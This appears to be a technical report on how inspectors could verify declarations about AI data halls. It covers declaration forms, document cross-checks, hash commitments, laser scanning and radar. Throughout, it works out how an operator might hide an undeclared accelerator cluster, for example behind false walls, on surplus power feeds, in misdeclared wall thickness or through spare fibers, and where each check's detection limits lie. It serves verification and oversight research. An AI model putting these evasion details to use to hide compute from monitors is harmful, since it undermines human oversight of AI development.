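| Accelerators per rack | 64 |
| Accelerators in total | 4,096 |
| Power per accelerator rack | 130 kilowatts |
| Power for all accelerator racks | 8.32 megawatts |
| Penetrations | 200 |

The power figures leave out pumps, fans, storage and network switches. At the 3 square meters per rack assumed earlier, the accelerator racks take up 192 square meters, or about 11 percent of the floor. Storage and network racks, coolant distribution units, power panels and space for expansion would account for the rest.

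Suppose the operator also wants to hide the 28-rack cluster described earlier, which takes up about 84 square meters. Its racks draw 120 kilowatts each, slightly less than the declared ones, so it needs about 3.4 megawatts. A false wall 2.8 meters in front of one of the short walls would create enough hidden floor space. A tape measure would show the discrepancy if the operator still declared the hall as 60 meters long. Declaring 57.2 meters would match the measurement, but the missing 2.8 meters would then have to appear elsewhere in the building's dimensions.

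### What the questionnaire would cover

An entry in the declaration is useful to an inspector only if an inspection could show it to be wrong. "Multiple cable openings, north wall" would fit almost any north wall. A better entry would describe opening N-14 as 100 millimeters across, 3.20 meters from the east corner, 2.75 meters above the floor, and holding two fiber cables.

The operator would also have to sign a statement that each list is complete. An inspector who then found a 201st opening in the hypothetical hall would have found a false declaration rather than just a gap in a list. The IAEA questionnaire has spaces for the reference numbers of attached drawings. A data-hall version could also ask for each drawing's revision number and date, so that the operator and the inspectors work from the same version of each drawing.

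A questionnaire with eight fields would cover the layout. Operators typically already have most of the information needed for the answers, although different departments and contractors may hold it.

| Field | Documents operators usually keep | Usual format |
|---|---|---|
| Rooms and dimensions | As-built floor plans and sections | PDF, drafting file or 3D building model |
| Penetrations | Log of fire seals, drawings of sleeves | Spreadsheet with photographs, PDF |
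| Power | Single-line diagram, lists of circuits at each panel | PDF or drafting file, spreadsheet |
| Cooling circuits | Piping diagram, report of flow tests | PDF or drafting file |
| Rack positions | Equipment database | Database export or spreadsheet |
| Cables | Installer's port-to-port list | Spreadsheet |
| External links | Telecommunications orders, fiber maps | PDF, map file |
| Planned changes | Construction schedule, change tickets, equipment orders | Export from scheduling or ticketing software |

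**Rooms and dimensions.** A floor plan accurate to 5 centimeters would easily expose the false wall. Small errors that add up are harder to catch. If ten rooms in a row are each 30 centimeters shorter than declared, 3 meters of the building are unaccounted for, but an inspector looking at any one room might not think the error worth pursuing. The declaration therefore needs the building's outside dimensions and the thickness of every wall, so that inspectors can check that the rooms and walls add up to the whole building. It must also include shafts, ceiling voids, sealed cavities and the space under a raised floor, which ordinary room lists tend to omit.

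**Penetrations.** The schedule of penetrations needs to list each opening's position to within a few centimeters, its size, its contents and the name of the space on the other side. It should include empty sleeves, since a technician can push a cable through one in minutes. Fire codes require builders to seal openings in fire-rated walls, so builders keep a log of these seals. The log may leave out openings in ordinary partitions and any hole that an electrician drilled later, so someone would probably have to survey the hall to complete the schedule.

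For inspection, the declared electrical layout has to extend to each rack connection, beyond the panel or busway where single-line diagrams often stop. It also has to give the rating of every transformer, breaker and battery system, and the normal position of each switch. A 130-kilowatt rack on a three-phase 415-volt supply draws about 181 amperes, so the operator would have to explain an 800-ampere breaker on that connection but not a 250-ampere one.

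Duplicate feeds complicate this comparison. If two complete supplies can each carry the whole hall, the operator has 16.6 megawatts of capacity for a load of 8.3 megawatts. The hidden cluster's 3.4 megawatts could run on the surplus as long as nothing failed. The operator should therefore declare the load each feed carries in normal operation and the load it would carry after a failure.

**Cooling circuits.** The rate at which water carries away heat equals its mass flow times its specific heat (about 4.2 kilojoules per kilogram per degree Celsius) times its rise in temperature. If water removes all 8.32 megawatts from the racks and warms by 10 degrees, about 200 liters must flow per second. At 2 meters per second, that flow needs a pipe about 36 centimeters across. The hidden cluster would need another 80 liters per second and a pipe about 23 centimeters across. Flow figures accurate to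 within 10 percent would be enough to expose a difference of that size. The piping diagram also has to show capped branches, where someone could later connect another circuit.

For rack positions, the declaration needs exact counts more than fine measurement. The nuclear inventory that Krawec takes as a model records the type, quantity, location and form of the material, and any changes since the last report. A data-hall equivalent would give each rack's identifier, grid position, equipment, power feeds and cooling connections. It should include storage racks, network racks and empty racks, because an operator could otherwise hide accelerators in a type of rack the form doesn't cover. Equipment databases are often out of date, so staff would need to walk the rows and correct the list before anyone signed it.

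**Cables.** If each accelerator has one network port, the cable list has at least 4,096 lines, not counting links between switches. An installer's list gives the port at each end and often the length, but it may not give the route. Inspectors need the route as a sequence of cable trays and penetrations to follow a cable through the building. The length is also worth declaring because inspectors would want to check a 40-meter cable between ports 5 meters apart, although a technician may simply have used what was in stock.

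**External links.** Telecommunications orders show the links that the operator pays for but may not show unused fibers, and a single cable from the street can contain hundreds of strands. The operator has to declare every strand, used or unused, and where it ends. The declaration also has to cover antennas, alarm lines and the connections that outside contractors use to control the cooling. This field should allow no margin of error, because one omitted strand could serve a hidden cluster.

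The new US export rule gives operators another reason to keep good records of these links. Morrison Foerster explains that one of the rule's licensing thresholds applies to the computing power that customers headquartered in China and certain other countries can use. BIS counts that power across "linked data centers", meaning sites that share resources and balance work as a unified whole. An operator needs a list of the connections between its sites to tell which ones belong together.

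The operator would declare each planned change in detail, for example that technicians will replace the switches in racks 12 to 15 between 6 and 10 April, and would list the cable records that will change. With a vaguer entry, such as "network upgrade, second quarter", the operator could justify almost any new cable that an inspector found in the spring. The operator's ticketing system probably has these details already, though perhaps only a few weeks ahead.

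### The desk examination

Inspectors would first have to match names across the operator's records. An electrical contractor may call a panel "PDU-3B" while the equipment database lists it as "Power 3 East", and the records can't be compared until someone establishes that both names refer to the same panel. The operator could spare inspectors most of this work by using one identifier for each room, opening, circuit and cable in every document. Software could then make most of the comparisons, if the operator supplied the records as data rather than scanned drawings.

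Each comparison has to run in both directions, for example from the loads on the single-line diagram to the floor plan and back. With two feeds per rack, the 64 accelerator racks account for 128 circuits. If the diagram shows 184 circuits of that size, the extra 56 could supply another 28 racks. These circuits may be spares for a planned expansion, in which case the floor plan should show 28 empty rack positions where they end.

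Every cable that leaves a room must pass through a declared opening. If its far end is several rooms away, the declared openings must form an unbroken route between the two ends. Inspectors can check this by treating rooms as points and openings as lines between them, then looking for any cable whose route has a gap. They should also look for openings with no declared purpose.

The drawings also show whether the declared contents of an opening would fit, but this is a weak check for undeclared fiber. Electricians often limit cables to 40 percent of a conduit's cross-section. Under that limit, a sleeve 100 millimeters across can hold 27 fiber cables that are each 12 millimeters thick, or nearly 3,900 fibers at 144 per cable. A declaration of 40 such cables would look wrong, but if it listed five, an undeclared sixth would easily fit. The check works better for cooling pipes, because an extra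 pipe would take up too much of the opening to go unnoticed.

Documents that other organizations hold are harder for an operator to falsify than its own. According to Krawec, the IAEA is effective in large part because it compares what states report with what its own inspectors collect and with other sources, such as published information. For a data hall, outside documents might include building permits, the electricity company's connection agreement and, in Europe, the yearly energy report.

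The annual total in the energy report could give inspectors a reason to ask questions, but it would rarely settle whether there is a hidden cluster. The 64 declared racks would use about 73 gigawatt-hours in a year at full power. The hidden cluster would add about 30, which would be obvious if the declared racks did run at full power. But if they averaged 60 percent of full power, they would use only 44 gigawatt-hours, and the hidden cluster would bring the total back to roughly 73.

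US export guidance already includes a similar comparison of a data center's infrastructure with its chips. Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026) describes a BIS list of warning signs that chips may be on their way to a forbidden user. One is that a data center's operator cannot confirm that it has enough power, cooling and space to run the chips it is buying. BIS also advises companies to look more closely at data centers above 10 megawatts, a little more than the hypothetical hall's racks draw. An inspector would instead look for more infrastructure than the declared machines need.

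An operator who planned a hidden room from the start could produce documents that agree with one another. The operator would have to omit the room from the floor plans and from the records of circuits, pipes, cables and openings, and staff would have to repeat the omission at every revision. This would involve many engineers and contractors, any of whom might make a mistake or reveal the room.

Honest operators will make mistakes in their declarations too, so inspectors have to be careful about how they ask for corrections. If inspectors report every mismatch they find, a dishonest operator learns which parts of a false declaration to fix. Inspectors could keep the original declaration, require written corrections, and hold back a few of the mismatches to investigate on site.

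### Protecting the drawings

A full declaration would be valuable to spies and saboteurs. The single-line diagram would show an attacker which equipment has no backup, and the schedule of penetrations would show where a cable could enter. The network topology might reveal to a competitor how the company connects its accelerators. The US government recognizes this kind of risk in its own secure rooms and, on the first page of the Fixed Facility Checklist, instructs applicants to classify the completed form as the rules require. An agreement between rivals would mean showing similar information to the other side.

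Satellite images can already show a data hall's substations, generators and chillers, so leaving their positions off a drawing would hide little. The images don't show which of those machines the hall could lose without shutting down. A single-line diagram could help reveal that, so the objection to declaring it remains serious.

The simplest protection is to leave out what inspectors do not need. They need ratings and connections, but not the settings of protective relays, the network addresses of control systems or the names of customers. Krawec proposes keeping hardware reports confidential, and suggests that developers might then be more willing to take part. Their willingness depends on whether they trust the organization that receives the reports.

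If sensitive documents stayed on site, as they did at Rokkasho, inspectors could read them in a locked room, use a computer with no network connection and leave their notes there. Any scans they made of the building could be kept in the same room. But inspectors would have to travel to do the desk examination, and the documents would mostly be kept in a building that the operator controls.

Managed access would let the operator conceal particular details during a visit. The IAEA's Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors wider access than the standard safeguards agreement does, allows this for commercial and security reasons, but the agency must still be able to give credible assurance that nothing undeclared is present. In a data hall, staff might cover screens and equipment labels, or mask customers' names on a floor plan. They could not reasonably put a whole room off limits, because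 the inspector would need to know what was in it.

Inspectors who leave the drawings behind need to know that the operator has not replaced them before the next visit. A cryptographic commitment can show this. It relies on a hash function, which produces the same kind of short code that the network taps would compute from traffic. If the function is sound, nobody can feasibly make another drawing with the same code. A hash tree combines the codes of many files into one. With eight drawings, it would work like this:

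1. The operator adds a long random number to each drawing and hashes the two together, which produces eight codes, h1 to h8. The random numbers stop inspectors from guessing the contents of a simple document and hashing their guesses until one matches.
2. The operator hashes the codes in pairs. Codes h1 and h2 produce h12, h3 and h4 produce h34, and so on.
3. The operator pairs the results again to produce h1234 and h5678, then hashes those two together. The final code is the root, which the inspectors take home.
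4. On a later visit, the inspectors ask to see drawing 5. The operator hands over the drawing, its random number and three other codes: h6, h78 and h1234.
5. The inspectors hash the drawing with its random number to get h5. They combine h5 with h6 to get h56, add h78 to get h5678, and add h1234 to get the root. If the result matches the root they took home, the operator has not changed the drawing.

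The inspectors learn nothing about the contents of the other seven drawings. This selective disclosure also works for much larger sets, because the number of extra codes grows slowly. A tree with 4,096 entries needs only 12, so each of the hall's 200 penetrations could have its own entry. If an inspector found an opening in a wall, the operator would have to reveal the matching entry or accept that the opening was undeclared.

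The two sides would have to agree in advance which document belongs at each position in the tree. Otherwise the operator could include two floor plans of the same room, one with the false wall and one without, and reveal whichever suited it. The two sides would also need a plan for replacing the hash function if cryptographers found a weakness in it. While the old function was still sound, they could check the stored drawings against the old root and then compute a new root with a stronger function.

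A matching root proves that a drawing is the one the operator committed to, but not that the drawing was ever accurate, because the operator can also hash a false floor plan. A room missing from every drawing is also missing from the tree, and an entry that nobody has opened might be a blank page.

Selective disclosure also hinders the desk examination. Inspectors cannot confirm that every cable has a penetration if they see only a tenth of the cables and a fifth of the penetrations. Zero-knowledge proofs, which establish a fact about data without revealing the data, could in principle show that the cable and penetration lists match. However, they would require a good deal of extra engineering, and matching lists could still be false.

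A simpler arrangement would let inspectors examine the complete set once on site and take only the root home. The operator would have to accept that the inspectors will remember some of what they saw. A spy on the inspection team could still learn which transformer matters most, so a state that regards its largest data halls as military assets might refuse even this.

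## Measuring rooms and surfaces with laser scans

A false floor plan can agree with every other document in a declaration, so inspectors have to measure the building. They could do much of this with a tape measure, but a laser scanner records every visible surface in a room as millions of points. Software can then compare the points with the declared design and, on later visits, with the first scan. The method is very good at finding misplaced walls but much worse at finding thin cables.

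### How a scan becomes a reference model

The standard instrument stands on a tripod and sweeps a laser beam around the room with a rotating mirror. It calculates the distance to each surface from the time the light takes to return, or from a shift in the phase of its wave. Each reflection gives a point with three coordinates, and surveyors call the full set a point cloud. The work then has four steps:

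1. Inspectors scan the room from several positions, because the beam stops at the first surface it hits and everything behind that surface stays blank.
2. Software aligns the scans. Each one has its own coordinates, centered on the scanner, so the software rotates and shifts it until the surfaces it shares with the other scans coincide. A common method, iterative closest point, pairs every point with the nearest point in the other scan and finds the movement that brings the pairs closest together. It repeats this until the fit stops improving.
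3. Inspectors lay the combined point cloud over the operator's three-dimensional model or drawings and measure how far each surface is from its declared position. Once they have resolved the discrepancies, the cloud becomes the reference model, the verified record of the space.
4. On a later visit they scan again, align the new cloud with the reference model, and have the software mark every surface that has moved.

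Jung, Lebrun and colleagues describe essentially this procedure for nuclear plants in *Modern Safeguards Tools for Efficient and Effective Design Information Verification*. They want the reference model to be high-resolution and scanned from many viewpoints, since every later comparison depends on it. Later scans can be rougher, and inspectors don't have to put the scanner back in the same places or even use the same type of scanner.

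A thorough first scan takes hours. In *Drift analysis and sectional post-processing of indoor simultaneous localization and mapping*, Keitaanniemi, Rönnholm and colleagues (2023) surveyed about 950 square meters of a Finnish university building with a tripod scanner. They needed 63 scans and three and a half hours, and aligned the scans with a mean error of 3 millimeters. At that rate, the hypothetical hall of 1,800 square meters would take about 120 scans and nearly seven hours, and rows of racks would probably add to both.

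### The smallest change a scan can show

Two scans of an unchanged wall never match exactly. The beam hits slightly different spots each time, every measured distance contains some error, and the two scans are never perfectly aligned. Inspectors therefore need a threshold below which they ignore a difference.

The simplest comparison measures the distance from each new point to the nearest old one. Anders and Höfle (2023), in *Principles and basic algorithms of 3D change detection and analysis*, explain that this can mislead because the nearest old point may lie on a different part of the surface, especially where the surface is rough or the points are unevenly spread. M3C2, a widely used alternative, fits a small plane to the points around a chosen spot to find the direction the surface faces. It then runs an imaginary cylinder through the spot in that direction and averages the positions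 of the points inside the cylinder, separately for each scan. The distance between the two averages is the change.

The smallest change that M3C2 can distinguish from error with 95 percent confidence is the level of detection (LoD):

LoD = 1.96 × ( √( s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂ ) + r )

Here s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations of the points' positions along the cylinder in the first and second scans, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of points in the cylinder, and r is the alignment error for the whole scene. The factor 1.96 sets the confidence at 95 percent.

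Suppose two tripod scans of a painted wall each have a scatter of 3 millimeters and 100 points in the cylinder, and the alignment error is also 3 millimeters. The square root is 0.42 millimeters, so the level of detection is 1.96 × 3.42, or 6.7 millimeters. Inspectors would ignore a shift of 5 millimeters and investigate one of 10. Collecting four times as many points would lower the threshold only to 6.3 millimeters, because nearly all of it comes from the alignment error.

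A false wall 2.8 meters from the declared one exceeds this threshold by a factor of about 400. A fiber cable 12 millimeters thick, fixed to the wall, is also thicker than the threshold, but the comparison misses it because M3C2 averages the cable with the bare wall beside it. In a cylinder 10 centimeters across, the cable covers about 15 percent of the area and moves the average by less than 2 millimeters. Shrinking the cylinder to 2 centimeters raises the shift to nearly 8 millimeters, but it leaves only about four points from each scan, which raises the threshold to 10 millimeters.

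Scan comparisons can also produce false alarms. The walls, floor and ceiling of the hypothetical hall cover 4,680 square meters, so checking one point every 10 centimeters requires 468,000 comparisons. At 95 percent confidence, up to 23,400 of them could exceed the threshold by chance. Most of these would be scattered, whereas a new wall or pipe would change many neighboring points, so inspectors should look for patches rather than single points.

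### Occlusion, misalignment and drift

Occlusion, which occurs when one object hides another from the scanner, can make a comparison of two scans show changes that never happened. If technicians remove a cabinet between scans, the second scan records the wall behind it, and the software may compare that wall with an unrelated surface nearby. Occlusion can also hide real changes, which matters more to an inspector, because an area missing from both scans shows no difference whatever the operator has done there. A change map should therefore mark the areas that the scans did not reach, so that nobody mistakes them for unchanged ones.

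Alignment can fail if too much of the room has changed. Iterative closest point moves one scan to reduce its differences from the other, including those caused by real changes, so after a large refit it may shift the whole scan to make the new racks fit the old ones. Anders and Höfle advise aligning on surfaces that haven't moved and checking the result on a separate set of stable surfaces. In a data hall, structural columns and outside walls would be good choices because they are much harder for an operator to move than partitions.

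Even a perfect fit can leave the cause of a mismatch uncertain. In *When to Trust the BIM*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026) consider a robot that compares a room with a building information model (BIM), a three-dimensional model in which each wall or pipe is a labeled object. If the room appears to be 20 centimeters from its place in the model, either the builders put it there or the robot has misjudged its own position, and the scan looks identical in both cases. More scanning inside the room doesn't help, but a view of a wall outside the door can show which explanation is correct.

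Their software withholds an answer when the geometry is not enough to determine one. In 7,200 simulated cases where it could detect a mismatch but not reliably explain it, it gave only 120 answers, one of them wrong. A comparison method that gave the same number of answers got 38 wrong. The practical lesson for inspectors is to carry the scans through the doorways and link them to the outside walls, because otherwise a room of exactly the declared size could stand some distance from its declared position, with unexplained space beside it.

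Mobile scanners are also prone to drift. A person carries the scanner through the building while software builds a map and works out the scanner's position on it, and small errors in position accumulate. Keitaanniemi and colleagues walked through their university building with a handheld scanner in ten minutes and found a drift error of 10.6 centimeters, mainly vertical and largest in the middle of the walk. Small rooms still had the right shape and size, so an operator would have had trouble noticing the error without a second source of measurements. The researchers warn that comparing a drifted scan with a tripod scan can show changes that do not exist.

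They reduced the error to 0.2 centimeters by cutting the walk into sections of about 30 seconds and fitting each section to the tripod scan. If the handheld scanner has a scatter of 20 millimeters, the cylinder contains 50 points, and the drift is treated as the alignment error, the formula above gives a threshold of about 21 centimeters before the correction and 1 centimeter after it. These figures are rough, because drift varies along the walk while the formula assumes one error for the whole scene. The correction also requires an existing, accurate tripod scan and must be fitted to surfaces that have not moved. If inspectors unknowingly used a displaced partition for the fit, the correction could remove the change they were looking for.

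### What nuclear inspectors have done with scanners

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre developed the scanner that inspectors used at Rokkasho and built its first prototype in 2002. According to Jung and colleagues, the system can represent a scene with millimeter accuracy in a few minutes and can detect any structural change, even a minor one. The accuracy is plausible for a tripod scanner, but the claim that it detects any change is too strong, because a scanner can't detect changes behind an obstruction. The paper comes from the organizations that developed and used the system, and it gives no rate of missed changes.

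By 2015 inspectors were still using the system only in limited circumstances because it was cumbersome and expensive, according to *New Tools for Facility Change Detection through 3D-Sensing for IAEA Safeguards* (Hall and Duchene, 2015). The Joint Research Centre had meanwhile mounted a mobile scanner on a backpack. In LIDAR Magazine's *Nuclear Inspections Made Portable* (2015), one of the Centre's scientists recalled that an inspection with fixed scanners had taken eight people a week, and expected that two people with the backpack would need one day. The scientist made this forecast before the first inspection with the backpack, and the article's writer was the sales director of the company that supplied the laser sensor. The article also quotes a paper by the developers, which acknowledges that mobile scanners give up some accuracy and resolution.

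*Sensor Tracking and Mapping (STeAM)* (Sanchez Belenguer, Taddei and colleagues, 2018) explains how the backpack's software limits drift. When the wearer returns to a place, the software recognizes it, measures the mismatch between its two records of the place, and spreads the correction over the whole route. If inspectors already have a reference model, the software aligns each new scan directly with it. A tablet then shows unchanged surfaces in green and changed ones in red as the inspector walks. In the report's example, a fire door built in a tunnel after the reference scan appears in red. Inspectors can also load a point cloud made from the design model, so they could compare a data hall with the operator's declaration as they walk through it.

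The longest published record of this kind of work comes from Onkalo, the Finnish repository for spent nuclear fuel. Its tunnels run for several kilometers about 450 meters underground, where satellite positioning doesn't work (Euronews, *nuclear inspection 3d scanner for easier checks at underground site*, 2018). *A Decade of 3D Laser Scanning for Design Information Verification* (Sanchez-Belenguer, Wolfart and colleagues, 2025; published in January 2026) describes the inspections there since 2014. After each excavation, inspectors verify the new section of tunnel with high-precision static scanners and add it to a reference model. They re-verify finished sections with mobile scanners, which detect changes from that model.

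Onkalo is good evidence that an inspectorate can combine slow, accurate first scans with quick repeat scans for a decade. It is weaker evidence about data halls, because a newly excavated tunnel contains little that could hide a wall. But tunnels are harder to scan in other ways. Rough rock increases the scatter in the M3C2 formula, and SKB, the Swedish nuclear waste company, found that workers had to wash a tunnel's walls and roof to get good results. SKB's survey located points to within 5 millimeters and compared the tunnel with its theoretical shape. Inspectors may eventually walk less, because drones and other autonomous machines should make design verification more efficient, according to a contribution to an IAEA symposium.

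### Finding missing space

A hidden room shows up as space that no declared room accounts for. Suppose a building measures 84.0 meters from end to end on the outside. The operator declares three rooms in a row, 60, 12 and 10 meters long, with four walls that are each 0.3 meters thick:

60 + 12 + 10 + (4 × 0.3) = 83.2 meters

Measurement error is very unlikely to explain the other 0.8 meters. The comparison uses eight measurements: the outside length, three room lengths and four wall thicknesses. If each has an independent standard error of 1 centimeter, the combined standard error is √8, or 2.8 centimeters, and the 95 percent margin is about 5.5 centimeters. Even if all eight measurements were wrong by 5 centimeters and the errors all added together, they would explain only half of the gap.

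The operator might have an innocent explanation, such as a pipe shaft or an insulation cavity left off the plan. If the building is 30 meters wide inside, the strip covers 24 square meters. That is much less than the 84 square meters the hidden cluster would need in ordinary rows, but it is enough for an undeclared cable route or a few racks turned sideways, so inspectors would want to open it.

An operator who expected this calculation could declare the walls as 0.5 meters thick, which brings the total to 84.0. Inspectors therefore have to measure the walls too. Aligning scans from both sides of a doorway puts both faces of the wall in the same coordinates, so software can calculate the thickness at every visible spot. A wall that is 0.3 meters thick at the door and 1.1 meters thick farther along would stand out.

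Someone with a handheld distance meter could do the same sum along one line in a few minutes. With a scan, inspectors can do it along every line, which matters if the hidden space is a closet in one corner rather than a strip across the building. They can also check heights by comparing the level of the roof outside with the levels of the ceilings, floors and slabs inside.

The sum works only where both ends of the measurement are accessible. A room dug beneath the floor slab doesn't change the outside of the building, and a wall shared with a neighboring building has no outside face to measure. Inspectors would have to examine those places with other tools, such as ground-penetrating radar or infrared imaging.

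### What racks and raised floors hide

A working hall is harder to scan than an empty one because equipment blocks the scanner's view. In a hall 6 meters high, a scanner on a mast taller than the racks might record most of the upper walls where pipes and cable trays don't block them. The lower part of a wall behind a row of racks may be visible only from a narrow passage, or not at all. Many operators also enclose the aisles with panels to separate hot and cold air, and each enclosure needs its own scans from inside.

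Laser scans can also miss dark or flat objects. In *Agent2BIM* (Wang and García de Soto, 2026), AI agents built models of a research laboratory from several kinds of scans and photographs. The agent that used only a tripod laser scan missed 7 of 16 monitors, because dark screens reflect few laser points, and 4 of 6 wall sockets, which barely stand out from the wall. In a data hall, racks are often black and might cause the same problem as the screens, and a flat plate covering a hole might be as hard to distinguish as a socket.

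Some halls have a raised floor of removable tiles, with cables, pipes or cooling air underneath. A scanner in the room records only the tops of the tiles. A floor of 1,800 square meters has 5,000 tiles if each is 60 centimeters square, and a space 60 centimeters deep beneath it has a volume of 1,080 cubic meters. Inspectors could lift a tile every few meters and lower a small scanner through the hole, but the floor's supports at the tile corners would still block many of the views.

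Inspectors could at least keep an exact record of what they have not seen. When a beam reaches a wall, the space between the scanner and the wall must be empty at that moment. The backpack software uses this to remove passers-by from its maps. If a later beam passes through a spot where an earlier scan recorded a surface, the object there must have moved. Software could divide a data hall into small cubes and label each empty, occupied or unreached. Inspectors could then use the unreached cubes to decide which tiles to lift and which panels to open.

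It is better to scan the hall before the racks and floor tiles arrive, much as inspectors at Onkalo scan each section of tunnel soon after it is excavated. In a hall that is already running, inspectors would depend much more on opening up enclosed spaces.

### Matching pipes and cable trays to a building model

To compare a pipe with its entry in the declaration, someone first has to recognize it in the point cloud. Technicians mostly do this by hand, but some tools automate it, including Cloud2BIM, an open-source program that turns point clouds into building models. *Open-source automatic pipeline for efficient conversion of large-scale point clouds to IFC* (2025), which introduced Cloud2BIM, notes that many existing tools perform poorly on complicated interiors or are sensitive to their settings. *From Point Clouds to Engineering Models* (2026) used Cloud2BIM as a baseline and reports that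 Cloud2BIM produced valid models for 70 building interiors and failed on three. But Cloud2BIM recognizes doors and windows by looking for rectangular gaps in walls, so it would be a poor tool for finding a round cable sleeve 10 centimeters across.

Wang and García de Soto ran a second test on the ceiling of an underground garage, which is more like the space above a data hall's racks than their laboratory is. The ceiling held 107 components, including about 119 meters of pipe and 60 meters of cable tray. The agents' results depended heavily on the type of data.

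| Data given to the agent | Components found, of 107 | Cable-tray sections found, of 8 | Components wrongly added | Median position error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 360-degree photographs | 12 | 0 | 53 | 113 cm |
| Phone laser scan with photographs | 91 | 4 | 8 | 4.9 cm |
| Tripod laser scan | 80 | 2 | 3 | 1.0 cm |
| Tripod laser scan with photographs | 99 | 8 | 0 | 0.0 cm |

The last row overstates performance because the researchers derived the correct answers from that run's output and then refined them by hand. The test also covered only one ceiling, with one run for each type of data. Still, the tripod scan without photographs missed a quarter of the components and six of the eight tray sections, though it located what it did find to within about a centimeter. It is therefore useful for checking the position of a declared pipe but unreliable for finding an undeclared cable tray.

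If inspectors give the software the operator's model, it may find more components but also copy the model's errors. In the garage, an existing model of the building raised the number of components found from photographs from 12 to 66. In the laboratory, the researchers supplied a rough model drawn from a floor plan. The agents that worked from photographs or video copied its floor dimensions of 14.7 by 10.1 meters, although the room's floor measured only about 10.2 by 7.9. With video, the rough model also reduced the share of components within 20 centimeters of their true position from 38 to 29 percent.

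A dishonest declaration would be a misleading model, made much more carefully. It is safer to build a model from the scan alone and then compare it with the declaration, even if this means more manual work.

### Keeping the equipment confidential

A scan of a working hall could reveal rack spacing, cooling pipe routes and the dimensions of unreleased machines. Photographs could add part numbers and labels. Owners can be cautious even about far less sensitive buildings. *Industrial3D* (2026), a collection of laser scans from water-treatment facilities, had design models for at least three of the scanned rooms but postponed comparing them with the scans, pending the owner's approval.

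An operator might offer to allow laser scans but no photographs. That would protect the labels, but the garage test suggests that inspectors would miss cable trays. Reducing the detail of the scans is often a better compromise. The backpack software can merge all the points within a small cube into one, and the user chooses the cube's size. With 5-centimeter cubes, a displaced wall would still be obvious, but the fittings on a server would disappear. Small penetrations would largely disappear too, so inspectors would need to examine them separately.

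A stricter option is to let inspectors take home only a map of changes. The nuclear system can already do something close to this. According to Jung and colleagues, it can log the location and extent of each area that has moved by more than a set threshold. In a data hall, the reference model and the new scan could stay on site under two seals, and the comparison could run on a computer that both sides had examined. The inspectors would leave with entries such as "north wall, 41.2 meters from the east corner, surface moved 0.35 meters". They would also need a cryptographic commitment to the reference model, like the one for the drawings.

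Such a list cannot reveal a room that the operator hid before the first scan, so inspectors would still have to study the full reference model at least once, on site. The threshold would also have to be negotiated. At 5 centimeters, a new fiber cable would never appear in the list, but at 5 millimeters, ordinary alignment errors could fill it with false entries.

The log can also leak information. After a refit, it would show the position and outline of every new rack, and several years of logs might let a reader reconstruct much of the hall. The two sides could agree to exclude the racks' declared positions from the comparison, but the operator could then alter whatever stood there without creating a log entry.

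## Finding hidden openings and cable runs

A laser scan cannot find an undeclared opening behind a panel or an undeclared conduit inside a slab, so inspectors need other instruments. Nuclear inspectors have mostly relied on blueprints, their own eyes and simple handheld tools, according to Jung and colleagues, but the IAEA has also approved radar and infrared cameras. These work well on metal objects near the surface and on warm pipes. They are much less reliable on plastic conduits containing glass fiber, so finding those depends heavily on whether inspectors saw the building before the builders closed its walls.

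### Radar in concrete and soil

To look inside a wall or floor, an inspector slides a radar antenna along it. The antenna sends in short pulses of radio waves, and part of each pulse bounces back wherever the electrical properties change, for instance at a steel bar, a pipe or an air-filled hole. The delay of the echo gives the depth:

depth = speed × time / 2

The formula divides by two because the pulse travels in and back out. At 0.12 meters per nanosecond, a typical speed in fairly dry concrete, an echo after 5 nanoseconds comes from a depth of 0.12 × 5 / 2 = 0.30 meters. Damp concrete slows the waves. *Cleareye In-Ground and In-Concrete DIV Inspections* (Braatz, Jones and colleagues, 2012) assumes electrical properties for its test walls that correspond to about 0.095 meters per nanosecond. At that speed, the same echo would come from a depth of 0.24 meters. Inspectors can remove most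 of the error from assuming the wrong speed by first scanning a piece of wall whose thickness they know.

The level of detail depends on the wavelength, which is the radar wave's speed divided by its frequency. At 0.12 meters per nanosecond, a 1.5-gigahertz antenna has a wavelength of 8 centimeters, and two conduits closer together than about half of that tend to show up as one echo. A 500-megahertz antenna, which the IAEA also uses, has a wavelength of 24 centimeters, so its image is coarser, but its signal penetrates farther. The material affects depth at least as much as the frequency does. Jung and colleagues put the reach of radar at up to 15 meters in dry sand, granite or concrete, and sometimes less than 1 meter in wet or clay soil.

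Braatz and colleagues, at the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in the United States, tested whether the IAEA could use radar in its design checks. They built concrete walls containing steel pipes and air-filled holes, then scanned the walls with their own experimental radar and a commercial one.

| Target in ordinary concrete | Radar | Greatest depth of reliable detection |
|---|---|---|
| Steel pipe about 7 cm across | Experimental | 30 cm |
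| Steel pipe about 4 cm across | Experimental | 20 cm |
| Air-filled hole 15 cm across | Experimental | 25 cm |
| Pipes behind a grid of steel bars | Experimental | 20 cm |
| Steel pipes | Commercial | 10 cm |

A real wall would probably give worse results. The bars in the test grid were 30 centimeters apart, but those in structural walls are often only 15 or 20 centimeters apart, and every bar adds reflections. The laboratory that read the images had also built the test walls, so its staff knew where to look. The walls contained no plastic conduits or fiber cables. An empty sleeve as large as the air-filled holes in the test should show up about as well as they did, but a thin cable without metal would give a much fainter echo.

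Radar failed completely in high-density concrete, which nuclear plants use as shielding, but sound waves did better. In a wall 30 centimeters thick, the echo from the far side disappeared wherever a pipe blocked it, which showed that an object was there but not what it was. A data hall has no ordinary need for such concrete, so inspectors would want to know why it was used.

Scanning every wall of the hypothetical hall would also take about 24 hours. The team moved the commercial radar along lines about 5 centimeters apart, horizontally and then vertically. At that spacing, the hall's 1,080 square meters of wall would need 43 kilometers of lines, scanned at half a meter per second. Inspectors would do better to use radar in places they already have a reason to question, such as a wall beside unexplained space, or where the telecommunications cables enter.

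Cables between buildings often run through an underground duct bank, a group of plastic conduits that builders usually encase in concrete. Braatz and colleagues buried similar materials in sandy soil and tested three radars on them. All three found a metal plate 1.2 meters down and a metal barrel at 2 meters. An empty plastic pipe at 1.5 meters was harder to detect, even though it was 60 centimeters across. Both commercial radars found it, but the laboratory's own radar missed it twice. A concrete barrel appeared in only one of four rounds of tests. The researchers think the barrel later absorbed moisture until its electrical properties nearly matched the soil's.

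An unused duct bank consists of empty plastic conduits in concrete, which are hard to detect with radar, so a radar image that shows no duct bank is weak evidence that none is there. Copper cables in the conduits would make the duct bank much easier to find. The soil in these tests held about 5 percent moisture, which is high for a desert but low for much of the ground where companies build data centers.

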